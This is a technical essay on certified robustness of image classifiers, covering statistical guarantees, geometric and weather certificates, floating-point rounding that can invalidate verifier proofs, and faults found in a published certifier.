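Mangal and colleagues prove a theorem that connects certified accuracy with images nobody has tested. Let D be the source of the images, such as all the photographs a certain camera will take in a certain job. Suppose an adversary adds a change δ of size at most ε to each image x drawn from D, choosing δ by any rule, random or deliberate. Then, averaged over D, the accuracy of f on the altered images is at least its certified accuracy on the unaltered ones.

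The theorem has two conditions. Images from D with different true labels must be at least 2ε apart, and the true label t must be constant in the ball around every image from D. The proof takes four steps:

1. On an altered image, the classifier is right if f(x + δ) = t(x + δ).
2. Since t is constant in the ball, t(x + δ) = t(x). The classifier is therefore right exactly when f(x + δ) = t(x).
3. Whatever δ the adversary chose, the classifier does at least as well as it would against the worst δ in the ball.
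4. If f is correct at x and has a certificate there, then f(x + δ) = f(x) = t(x) even for the worst δ.

Every image that counts towards certified accuracy is therefore still classified correctly after the attack, so certified accuracy is at most the accuracy under attack. Mangal and colleagues mistakenly state the theorem with a strict "less than". A classifier that always answers "cat" is a counterexample to the strict version, because with ten equally common labels its certified accuracy and its accuracy under any attack are both 10%.

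The proof relies on label constancy, in step 2, and never uses the distance between classes. The distance condition is redundant because label constancy implies it. If two images with different labels were less than 2ε apart, the point halfway between them would lie in both balls and would need both labels.

This condition fails on MNIST. Melis and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 94.0% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. At that radius, Tramèr and colleagues found that 26% of hand-edited digits looked like a different digit to most people. If that rate holds across the test set, at least 20% of the images (94 + 26 − 100) are correctly classified, certified, and within reach of an edit that changes what people see. An adversary could therefore use such edits to reduce accuracy to 80% or lower, whereas the theorem would guarantee at least 94% if its conditions held. The 26% comes from only 50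 edited images, but the true rate would have to be 6% or lower to remove the contradiction.

Step 2 is unnecessary if "right" means matching the label of the original image. The theorem then holds on any data, but it guarantees only that an attack cannot change a correct answer, even if the attack has turned an image of a 3 into an image of a 5.

### Sampling error

The theorem is about the average over D, which nobody can compute. Researchers can only measure certified accuracy on a finite test set, and Mangal and colleagues note that Hoeffding's inequality links the two. For n images drawn independently from D, the chance that the measured figure exceeds the true one by t or more is at most

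exp(−2nt²).

Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives t = √(ln 20 / 2n), where ln 20 ≈ 3.0. The true figure then lies above the measured one minus t, with 95% confidence:

| Test images | Margin t |
|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 points |
| 500 | 5.5 points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points |
| 50,000 | 0.5 points |

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 81.7% on them supports a claim of at least 80.5% on new images from the same source. If the theorem's conditions hold, the network's accuracy on new images is at least 80.5% under every ℓ2 attack of size up to 36/255. This claim is strong because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But it is an average, so the network's failures may all be on one kind of image.

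The margin is wider for smoothing, which researchers typically test on 500 ImageNet images to save time. A measured 42.2% on 500 images would support a claim of only 36.7% on new images. The certificates themselves can also be wrong, which adds a much smaller error. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), for example, uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and allows each certificate a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which inflates the measured figure by at most 0.1 points on average.

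Hoeffding's inequality also requires that nobody used the test images to choose the network. If a team trains 100 networks and reports the one that does best on the test images, the ln 20 in the formula for the margin becomes ln 2,000, and the margin for 10,000 images grows from 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points. On public test sets the real number of attempts is unknown, since each new method builds on those that did well on the same images.

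### Very rare errors

A margin of one point is good enough for comparing methods. But someone who wants to put a classifier in a vehicle may need to show that it errs less than once in a million images, which would take many more test images.

If a classifier's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors on n fresh images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5% is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 labelled images with no errors, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. A single error raises the first number to about 47,000. Classifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set perfectly would show only that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

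Certificates do not reduce these numbers. The error rate is how often the classifier fails on fresh draws from the source. A certificate on a labelled image extends one test to every point in a ball, but those points are all variations on a single draw. Certificates on unlabelled images add nothing to the estimate, because swapping two of the network's label names leaves all of them valid but can change its error rate.

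The same arithmetic applies to a system that acts only on certified answers. To show that certified errors occur on fewer than 1 in 100,000 images, its developers need to test it on about 300,000 labelled images from the intended use and find no certified errors. Abstaining can make that result more likely because it removes errors near the decision boundary, but it doesn't reduce the number of images needed.

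### Does a new photograph fall inside an old ball?

Certified balls could in principle make this counting unnecessary. Suppose a new photograph lies within ε of a certified test image that the classifier labels correctly. If the true label is the same throughout the ball around that image, the classifier is also right about the new photograph, and nobody has to label it. With enough labelled images, the balls might cover every photograph a camera is likely to take.

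Yang and colleagues measured distances between CIFAR-10 classes, which show that no ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a training image contains a test image of another class. But coverage depends on how many of these balls contain a test image of the same class, which can't be determined from these distances.

A simple calculation suggests that very few do. Imagine two photographs of the same motionless scene, taken a moment apart. They differ only by the camera's random noise. Let this noise have a standard deviation of one brightness level out of 255, independently in every pixel value. For d pixel values, the ℓ2 distance between the two photographs is about √(2d) levels:

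- For a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 values, the distance is 78 levels, or 0.31 on the scale from 0 to 1. The certified radius of 36/255 is 0.14.
- For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 values, the distance is 549 levels, or 2.15. That is more than twice the larger radius in the table of results and 15 times the smaller one.

So the second photograph falls outside the ball around the first, although nothing in the scene has changed. Real noise depends on the camera and the light, and shrinking a photograph reduces it. But for the ImageNet picture to stay within 36/255, the noise would have to be below 0.07 of a level, far less than rounding to whole levels introduces. In the ℓ∞ norm, the second photograph can stay inside the ball if the radius is large enough. Among 3,072 values with this much Gaussian noise, the largest difference is typically about 5 levels, which exceeds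 a radius of 2/255 but is well within 8/255.

A photograph of a different cat is much further from the original image than a second exposure of the same cat is. Covering such variety with balls would be hopeless even if pictures differed in only 20 pixel values, each free to take any brightness. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 spans about a sixteenth of the range in each value, so covering all the combinations would take 16²⁰ balls, or about 10²⁴. Real photographs don't fill the space so evenly, but they also vary in far more than 20 ways.

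The system can run the certifier on the new photograph itself, but this gives a ball around the image without a label for its centre. A test image's label would support the new image's classification only if the balls around the two images overlapped.

### Properties of the whole input space

Another way to cover new images is to prove something about all inputs at once. The obvious property to prove is global robustness, which requires f to be locally robust at every possible input. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that a classifier on real-valued inputs can be globally robust only if it gives every input the same output. If two inputs have different outputs, the output must change at some point on the straight line between them, and every ball around that point, however small, contains inputs with different outputs.

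The example uses a linear classifier with one input feature, fitted to five training points. The points at 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, and those at 0.7 and 1 belong to class 1. The fitted classifier switches classes at about 0.6946. The closest training point is 0.7, so all five points have certificates for any radius below 0.0054. An input at the switching point itself has no certificate for any positive radius, because inputs arbitrarily close to it get different classes. The argument also works for images with whole-number brightness levels, as long as the radius ε is at least one level.

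From this, Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that attempts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile" and that any classifier declared locally robust is certain not to be. The proof does not establish this, because local robustness is a property of a classifier at one input, and a certificate at 0.7 remains valid whatever happens at 0.6946. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about 1% of them lie within 0.0054 of the switch. How much the failures matter depends on how often real inputs land that close to it.

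They anticipate this reply and answer that an estimated distribution may be wrong, because it rests on a negligible fraction of the input space, and that even a correct one makes some inputs unlikely, not impossible. Both points are true and apply to every statement about unseen images in this section. These points rule out an absolute guarantee for all inputs, but still allow a statistical guarantee for inputs from a known source.

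A classifier can avoid this impossibility by abstaining near its boundaries. Brau and colleagues describe a design called GloRo, which adds an "abstain" score equal to the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant. The network abstains whenever this score is the highest, which happens exactly when the Lipschitz margin is too small for a certificate of radius ε. If the network labels two inputs that lie within 2ε of each other, it must give them the same label, because the point halfway between them lies in both certified balls.

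For the two-pixel linear classifier, with ε = 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm, this means abstaining whenever the score lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which leaves a strip 0.2 wide between the "light" and "dark" regions. The guarantee holds for every possible input, so it is broader in scope than any test. But it only keeps regions with different labels apart, so a picture of a frog may still lie deep inside the "stop sign" region.

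*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the impossibility in another way, with a definition that requires one of the network's output scores to differ by at most δ between any two inputs within ε of each other, anywhere in a stated range. Ordinary networks can meet this definition for some δ because scores can change gradually even where the label changes abruptly.

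To prove it, a verifier tracks the difference between two runs of the network. In the small ReLU network used earlier, suppose the two inputs differ by at most 0.1 in each pixel. Then x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 each differ by at most 0.2 between the runs. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so h₁ and h₂ also differ by at most 0.2, and the score 5h₂ − 6h₁ differs by at most 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2. This bound is too high, because changes to the two pixels cannot produce both largest differences at once. The true maximum is 1.2. Fukuda and colleagues tighten such bounds by splitting the problem according to whether the difference at a chosen neuron is positive or negative. On 817 problems, from aircraft collision avoidance to traffic signs, their tool solved more than methods that split on single runs.

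A global bound of this kind makes it easy to certify new images. With δ = 1.2, every input whose score is further than 1.2 from zero keeps its label throughout an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1. The input (0.9, 0.9) has a score of 1.5, so it is certified without a separate proof. Certifying an image this way gives no additional reason to trust that its label is correct.

### Weighting regions by how often they occur

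A failure matters in proportion to how often it occurs in use. Engineers call the distribution of inputs in use the operational profile. Zhao, Dong, Huang and colleagues base a reliability estimate on this profile, in the work that introduced the term "astuteness" above. They divide the input space into small regions. If pᵢ is the share of inputs in use that fall in region i, and uᵢ is the chance that the classifier is wrong there, then the chance of an error on the next input is the sum of pᵢ · uᵢ over all regions.

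A classifier that detects dark surfaces might get 90% of its images in daylight, 9% at dusk and 1% on floodlit nights. If its error rates in those conditions are 0.1%, 1% and 40%, its overall error rate is 0.09% + 0.09% + 0.40% = 0.58%, and most of the errors come from the rarest condition. A test set containing only daylight images would give an error rate of about 0.1%, roughly a sixth of the true rate.

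Certificates are useful in this scheme. If a region fits inside a certified ball and the true label is constant there, then uᵢ is either 0 or 1, and one labelled image from the region is enough to tell which. Without the certificate, even many labelled images from the region could only make a low uᵢ probable.

But regions small enough for certificates are so numerous that nearly every test image will be alone in its own region. The standard Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation belongs to an unseen category is the number of categories seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. With 10,000 images in 10,000 different regions, the estimate is 100%. The next image will almost certainly fall in a region where uᵢ is unknown, and certificates in other regions provide no information about it.

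To get a usable number, an assessor must assume that neighbouring regions have similar error rates, or use larger regions that no certificate covers. The assessor must also estimate the shares pᵢ. For images this means estimating a probability density over thousands of pixel values, the same task that made Zhang and Sun's ceiling for CIFAR-10 doubtful. The result can still be a better guide than plain test accuracy because it weights rare conditions by their estimated frequency, but the statistical model is less reliable than the proofs.

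### Identical training, different random seed

When developers retrain a network, a figure for the old network may not hold for the new one. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the training images. They stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set, then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for every network, allowing five minutes per image.

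| ℓ∞ radius | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

Networks with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary tests can differ greatly in how many certificates they get. The accuracy of the ten networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, partly because the stopping rule held it close to 99.4%, but the share of images certified differed by 83 points between the best and worst networks.

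The radii were chosen where the effect is largest. The mean share of certified images falls by 59 points between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, so a small shift in a network's typical radius changes its share a great deal. A standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a shift of about 0.001, or a seventh of the radius. This moderate difference in robustness looks extreme because every image is close to the threshold.

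Le and Cao also trained ten networks to recognise frost in photographs of Mars, and the standard deviation across seeds was between 4.9 and 11.8 points. To test whether the seeds that did well on some images also did well on others, they split the 100 test images into halves and compared each network's results on the two. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST but fell as low as 0.31 on the Mars images. They take this as a sign that robustness may not carry over to new data. The small sample is a simpler explanation. At the radius with the lowest correlation, seeds differed by about 6 points, while a share of 62% measured on 50 images has a sampling error of about 7 points. Even real differences of that size would be hard to reproduce on the second half.

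Le and Cao also compared their results with eleven papers on certified training, including LipNeXt. None reported confidence intervals, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points, well below 28.9. But those papers train networks specifically for certification, while Le and Cao trained theirs in the ordinary way, so the spread may be much smaller in the published work. Nobody can tell until the researchers report results for several seeds. The results of Melis and colleagues give some reason for concern. They retrained a rival method, CC-DIST, with their own teacher network and certified 59.8% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, where its developer had reported 64.6%. The difference is ten times the gap between the two best methods.

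None of this weakens the guarantee for a network that has not changed since it was tested. But a developer who retrains the network, even on the same data, has to certify and test it again. Choosing the seed with the most certificates is legitimate, provided that the final figure comes from images that were not used to make the choice.

### Images from a different source

Every bound above assumes that new images come from the same source as the test images. If the source changes, ordinary accuracy can fall sharply, and certified accuracy can never exceed it. For example, the network of Franco and colleagues labelled only 38.6% of the randomly rescaled traffic signs correctly, so its certified accuracy on them cannot be higher than that at any radius.

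The theorem allows the distribution of images to change, but only if each altered image lies within ε of an image from the old source. A second exposure of the same scene can already be further away than that. Mangal and colleagues cite work in which ℓp robustness also helped on unfamiliar kinds of data. But in experiments by Moayeri and colleagues, networks trained for ℓ2 robustness lost more accuracy than ordinary ones when the backgrounds changed.

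Suppose a share ρ of the images in use comes from a new source and the rest come from the same source as the test images. Even if the classifier gets every image from the new source wrong, its accuracy under attack is at least (1 − ρ) times the certified accuracy. For LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 with ρ = 20%, the bound falls from 81.7% to 65.4%, before allowing for sampling error. The formula requires knowing ρ, and certified radii are an unreliable way to detect images from a new source.

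## Do the certified perturbations match changes in the world?

Camera noise alone can push a second photograph of a motionless scene out of a certified ball, and movement changes pixel values far more than noise does. Suppose a 224 × 224 colour image is black on the left and white on the right, and the edge between the halves moves by one pixel. One column of 224 pixels flips, so 672 values across the three colour channels change by 255 brightness levels each, while a typical ℓ∞ certificate covers 8 levels or fewer. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 size of the change is √672 ≈ 26, which is larger than the change of 19 that replaced the goldfinch with a pineapple.

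A shift by a fraction of a pixel blends black and white, so the values change by that fraction of 255. A radius of 8/255 therefore covers a shift of about 1/32 of a pixel. If the camera has a 90-degree field of view, turning it by one degree moves the centre of this image by about 2 pixels, so a shift of 1/32 of a pixel corresponds to a turn of about 0.016 degrees.

An ℓ2 radius can look more generous than it is. If all d pixel values change by the same amount a, the ℓ2 size of the change is √(d · a²) = a√d. Setting this equal to the radius r gives

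a = r/√d.

The example image has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and √d ≈ 388. If every value changes equally, a radius of 1 allows a change of 1/388 ≈ 0.0026 per value, or about 0.66 of a level, where one level is 1/255. A cloud that darkens the whole picture by ten levels makes a change about 15 times as large. At LipNeXt's smaller ImageNet radius of 36/255, the allowed change is 0.09 of a level.

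Larger balls would not solve the problem, even if verifiers could handle them. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a ball large enough to contain a night-time version of an image also contains images that no camera could form. A classifier may fail on those images and still work well at night.

### From a range of angles to a set of images

The alternative is to describe the change itself. Researchers choose a range for a parameter such as the angle of rotation, bound the set of images that the range produces, and run a verifier on that set. If T_κ(x) is the image x transformed with parameter κ, and B is the chosen range, the property to prove is

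for all κ in B: f(T_κ(x)) = f(x).

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepG, a tool that certifies robustness to rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing, alone or combined with changes in brightness and contrast. To find a pixel's value in a rotated image, DeepG traces the pixel back to its position in the original and interpolates between the four nearest pixels. As the angle changes, the value follows a curve, which DeepG encloses between two straight lines.

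In one example, the angle φ runs from 0 to π/4 radians (45 degrees). At angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, one pixel has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The line 1.07 − 0.90φ lies on or below all five points, but the pixel's value could fall below the line at other angles. A limit on how fast the value can change with φ guarantees that it falls at most 0.08 below the line. DeepG lowers the line by 0.08 plus a tolerance of 0.02, which gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, a valid lower bound at every angle in the range.

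Because the bounds for all pixels depend on the same φ, the verifier can account for how the pixels change together. Separate intervals for each pixel lose this information, just as interval bounds in the small ReLU network combined values that no single image could produce. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction on MNIST, DeepG certified 77% of images, while intervals certified none.

The table gives results for networks trained on these transformations. The percentages are shares of the images the network classified correctly before any transformation. The third column shows the share of those images for which at least one of 100 random transformations changed the label.

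| Images | Range of changes | Label changed | Certified by DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation ±30° | 0.0% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±10° | 10.8% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 5.6% | 54.2% |

These ranges are much closer to everyday changes than a shift of 1/32 of a pixel is. But certification is harder when several changes combine. In the second row, random search found no failures, but DeepG did not certify two thirds of the images.

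In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) replaced DeepG's slowest steps with parallel calculations on a graphics processor. This cut the time per image for CIFAR-10 rotations of ±10° from 2,390 seconds to 7.6. They count all test images, including those the network gets wrong, so the 87.8% in the table becomes 65%. Their results also show that loose bounds cause some refusals. When they split the MNIST range of ±30° into 6° pieces, they certified 86% of images. With 1° pieces they certified 98%, which was every image the network classified correctly. On TinyImageNet, with a network not specially trained for rotation, they certified 18% of images for ±5°.

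Developers can also train networks specifically for these certificates. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built a verifier fast enough to use during training and verified a self-driving network against geometric changes.

Randomized smoothing can certify robustness to blur. *TSS* (2020) applies random amounts of a transformation such as blur in place of random pixel noise. Two Gaussian blurs in succession have the same effect as one blur whose variance is the sum of theirs. Any blur already in the image shifts the distribution of total blur, much as a pixel change shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The procedure estimates p_A and p_B from random copies as before and converts them into a certified range of blur strengths. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to more complex transformations and performs similarly to *TSS* on Gaussian blur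 and shifts.

### Moving the camera

Rotating a flat picture is a poor model of a moving camera, because perspective makes near objects shift and grow more than distant ones. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) accounts for perspective on flat surfaces such as traffic signs and runways. When a camera moves, its image of a flat surface changes by a homography, a mapping that can be calculated exactly from the camera's old and new positions. The paper then bounds each pixel in much the same way as DeepG. A homography also fits any scene if the camera only turns on the spot, but it doesn't fit a street with pedestrians when the camera changes position, because objects at different depths shift by different amounts.

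The researchers tested rotations of 0 to 5 degrees and movements of 0 to 1 metre, one at a time, on 100 images per dataset. For sideways turns (yaw), they certified 25% of the MNIST images and 7% of the CIFAR-10 images. For the traffic signs, they certified none under any of the six kinds of movement, although 178 runs reached the time limit without an answer. Nobody photographed the MNIST digits with a moving camera, so the researchers had to choose a focal length, and the meaning of a degree or a metre for those images depends on that choice.

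The more realistic test used a network that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible and that had no robustness training. Only 16% of its test images got a certificate for movements of up to 10 centimetres, a distance that an aircraft approaching at 60 metres per second covers in less than two milliseconds. Only 1% got a certificate for rotations of up to one degree.

For scenes that are not flat, *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* starts from a dense three-dimensional scan and computes what the camera would see from each position. This approach needs a scan of every place it covers, and the ranges of camera motion have been tiny. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark of this kind, made from scans of indoor rooms, with movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre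 and turns of about 0.00025 degrees. Those turns are about a sixtieth of the turn that an ordinary ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 covers in the edge example, so describing a change physically does not by itself make the certificate cover more.

### Weather from a learned generator

No short formula describes what snow does to a photograph. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, includes a method that Wu and colleagues published in 2022, which learns the change from data. A second network G, the generator, takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, and produces a changed version of x. One value of z might give light snow and another heavy snow. The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one large network and tries to prove that

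f(G(x, z)) = f(x) for all z with ‖z‖ ≤ r.

Most classifiers use ReLUs, but generators often use smooth S-shaped functions, which standard verifiers bound loosely. Wu and colleagues start with a rough bound and refine it wherever the verifier returns a counterexample that the real network would not produce. They tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The proof covers every image the generator can produce within the range, but whether it covers real snow depends on the generator. If real snow sticks to signs in a way that was missing from the training data, those images lie outside the set, and the classifier may fail on them despite a valid certificate. The generator may also produce images that no snowfall would produce, and certification can then fail for a classifier that works well in real snow. The radius r has no physical unit, so weather records can't be used to find how often snow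 exceeds it.

Mangal and colleagues object to certificates that use a second network to judge whether two images are similar, because an attacker could fool both networks at once. The objection applies only partly to a generator. The verifier analyses the generator's weights too, so the proof about the combined network is sound. But the generator's images may not match the effects of real weather, and a better verifier cannot reduce that risk.

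A modelled perturbation can look realistic and still affect a network differently from the change it models. Ghalan and colleagues tried a standard physical formula for fog, which accounted for about 85% of the variation in the road area of their simulator's fog images. But their steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, so they abandoned the formula.

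### Steering between recorded conditions

Instead, Ghalan and colleagues took their images from CARLA, a driving simulator that can render the same view in different weather. They trained small networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering command, two for a highway and two for a city road. One network on each road had seen only clear conditions, and the other had also seen fog, night and low sun. For each of 133 positions along the city road, they rendered a clear image and a degraded one, and defined all the blends between them:

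x(s) = clear + s · (degraded − clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The certificate covers every choice of strength s at every position, including choices that vary along the road. Even with only ten strengths per position, there would be 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to test by driving. The verifier took a few minutes for each network and condition.

The property limits how far the blended images can move the steering from its value on the clear image. Averaged over all positions, this deviation must be at most 1.2% of the maximum steering angle of 70 degrees, or about 0.84 degrees. Ghalan and colleagues derived the limit from the lane width. The car has 0.668 metres of room on each side, and at 20 miles per hour a steering error of 0.84 degrees uses up that room in 1.85 seconds.

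Twelve tests remain after excluding the clear condition, where the deviation is zero by definition. Five produced a certificate, and in all five the car stayed in its lane in simulation, though in one it used the entire margin. In the seven tests that produced no certificate, the car left the lane five times and stayed in it twice. This is good agreement for a calculation that involves no driving, but the certified property is weaker than staying in the lane.

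One weakness is that averaging the deviation over 133 positions can hide a brief, serious error. The positions are 1.6 seconds apart, so an error lasting 1.85 seconds affects one or two of them. A deviation of ten times the limit at two neighbouring positions would send the car out of its lane but would raise the average by only 20/133, or 0.15 of the limit. Ghalan and colleagues first tried using the deviation at the worst single position, but dropped this measure because it rejected networks that drove cleanly.

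Two of the failures suggest that this matters. On the city road, the car left its lane in full-strength fog and low sun when driven by the network trained only in clear conditions. The network's average deviations in those conditions were only 0.69 and 0.37 times the limit. It failed verification only because its deviation reached 1.01 and 1.87 times the limit at intermediate strengths. Those deviations can't explain why the car left its lane at full strength, although Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failures lay between the test cases. More likely, the criterion misses some failures, either because errors average out or because a drifting car's camera views the road from positions where nobody recorded an image.

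The blends also only approximate intermediate weather. Real fog hides distant objects before near ones, whereas a blend fades the whole picture by the same fraction.

### Norm balls as a starting point

Mangal and colleagues know that rotations don't fit into norm balls, but defend the balls as a minimum requirement and the "bedrock" for wider certificates. Part of this is clearly right, since DeepG and the camera methods bound parameters instead of pixels but still pass the resulting set of images to verifiers developed for norm balls.

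Some norm robustness is also needed in practice. The images produced by rotating one photograph form a curve in the space of all images. A real photograph taken from the new angle contains different camera noise, so it will almost never lie exactly on that curve. A certificate for real rotated photographs therefore also has to cover a small ball around each point on the curve.

Experiments are needed to determine whether norm robustness carries over to other changes. Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which it did. Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network in six ways and tested each version on shifts of up to two pixels in each direction. In the table, "certified training" means training against a bound on the worst error.

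| Training | Random shifts changed the label | Certified by DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 45.5% | 20.2% |
| ℓ∞ certified training | 51.0% | 17.0% |
| Shifted images | 4.0% | 46.5% |
| Shifted images and ℓ∞ adversarial training | 1.0% | 77.0% |
| Shifted images and ℓ∞ certified training | 6.0% | 66.0% |

Norm training alone hardly protected the network from shifts. Combined with shifted training images, it raised the share of certified images from 46.5% to 77%. Balunović and colleagues explain that the loose bounds around a transformed image act like noise in the pixel values, so a network that tolerates noise is easier to verify. This suggests that norm robustness can help produce wider certificates but can't replace them. Durand and colleagues likewise found that adversarially trained networks could be highly vulnerable to camera movement.

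### Stability over a different set

Replacing the ball with a set of rotated or foggy images changes only one of the three premises for concluding that a classification is correct. The classifier still has to be right at the centre, and the true label still has to stay the same across the new set. The label changes, for example, if the set includes rotations that turn a 6 upside down into a 9.

The experiments assume or ensure the first of these premises, that the network is right about the original image. Balunović and colleagues discarded images that the network misclassified before any transformation. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues explicitly assume that the classifier is right about the original image, and the networks in the indoor camera benchmark are correct at the starting position. Ghalan and colleagues call the clear image "a reference and not ground truth", and rely on test drives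 to check the steering in clear conditions. Their property never compares the network's output with the position of the road, so a network that steers towards the kerb equally in sunshine and fog has a deviation of zero.

Without this premise, geometric certificates can certify wrong labels, just as ℓ2 certificates can. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses DeepG to certify images that an attacker has altered to get a wrong label. The proof guarantees that the label stays wrong throughout a range of rotations or shifts.

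## Does the proof hold for the program that runs?

The proof behind a robustness certificate usually assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep about 7 significant decimal digits in the 32-bit format and 16 in the 64-bit format, and they round the result of almost every operation. The program that runs therefore computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

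Because of rounding, the order in which a program adds numbers can change the total. Suppose a classifier adds three pixel values and returns "light" if the total is above 0.6 and "dark" otherwise. For the image (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), a 64-bit program that adds from left to right gets 0.6000000000000001 and returns "light". If it adds the last two values first, it gets 0.6 and returns "dark". Rounding can change the label only for images almost exactly on the decision boundary, but a certificate covers every image in a ball, and the largest ball that a certifier can justify may reach the boundary.

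Rounding can spoil a certificate in two places: the certifier's calculation of the radius, and the network's calculation of the scores.

### Radii that come out too large

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, looked for images just inside a computed radius that get a different label. On random linear classifiers, for which the radius formula is exact, they found one in about half of the cases when they calculated the size of each change in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. When they required the true size to be within the radius, the rate fell to about 5%. Many of the other successes may therefore come from errors in measuring the change rather than from false certificates. For linear classifiers trained to separate pairs of MNIST digits, the highest rates were 23% by the looser measure and 0.16% by the stricter one.

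They tested neural networks only by the looser measure. For a small MNIST network with ordinary training, they first found a counterexample for each of 9,671 images, then used a verifier to check whether the network was robust at exactly the counterexample's distance from the image. The verifier wrongly reported that it was for 1,531 images, or 15.8%.

These errors can be tiny. In one MNIST example, the radius was wrong only in the 13th decimal place. But no fixed safety margin subtracted from the radius is always enough. With inputs in the billions and weights of a few billionths, the error in a linear classifier's radius grew to about 1,000. Interval arithmetic is a sound remedy for the certifier's part of the problem. At every step the certifier keeps a lower bound, which it rounds down, and an upper bound, which it rounds up. It then reports the lower bound on the radius. With this change,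 the attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

### One network, several results

A correct bound on the exact output may not hold for the output the deployed program computes. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the exact output, and practically sound if it bounds every output the deployed program can produce.

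One example is a neuron that adds 512 ones, then adds 16,777,216 (2²⁴), then subtracts 16,777,216. In the 32-bit format, this order gives 512. If the neuron adds the large number first, each added 1 is lost to rounding, because the format cannot store 16,777,217, and the result is 0. A verifier that follows the first order gets an interval containing only 512, which is correct in exact arithmetic but excludes the 0 that the second order produces.

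They prove that such a miss is always possible when the deployed program may add numbers in any order. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't prevent it. If the order is fixed and known, interval arithmetic that follows the same order, precision and rounding rules is practically sound. But the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images the program processes at once.

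To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues used such neurons as hidden switches in an MNIST network. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly with the switch off and 0.11% with it on. In one version, the switch's state depended on whether the network ran in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. Another version, running on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% of images correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

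The experiment tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten configurations missed the precision switch and the hardest of the three order switches, and all ten caught the easiest. The hardest order switch never turned on in the eight environments tested, so in that case the verifiers missed a failure that was possible but not observed. The experiment shows that a network's supplier can hide a failure from a verifier, but it does not measure how often an honestly trained network's labels change from one machine to another.

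The verifier may not read the same network file as the device. *TorchLean* (2026) points out that verifiers typically receive an exported copy, and that each conversion may change what the network computes. It addresses this by using a single shared definition to run and verify the network. Exchange formats also leave out details such as the number format. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, which some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign's output never falls as its input rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does, so a proof that relies on this property can fail.

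### Faults in a published certifier

Certifiers are programs too, and they can contain ordinary bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three faults in the program that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson had published for GloRo, the design that abstains near its boundaries:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the program adds a tiny constant at one step. When a layer's weights are small, this makes its Lipschitz constant come out too low.
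- When all the scores are equal, the program certifies the output at every radius, although the input lies exactly on a decision boundary.
- When weights are close to the smallest number the format can hold, rounding produces a Lipschitz constant of zero, and the program certifies everything.

They exploited the first fault by taking an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halving the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which leaves the true Lipschitz constants essentially unchanged. The program then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. The team found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the program had certified all 8,682.

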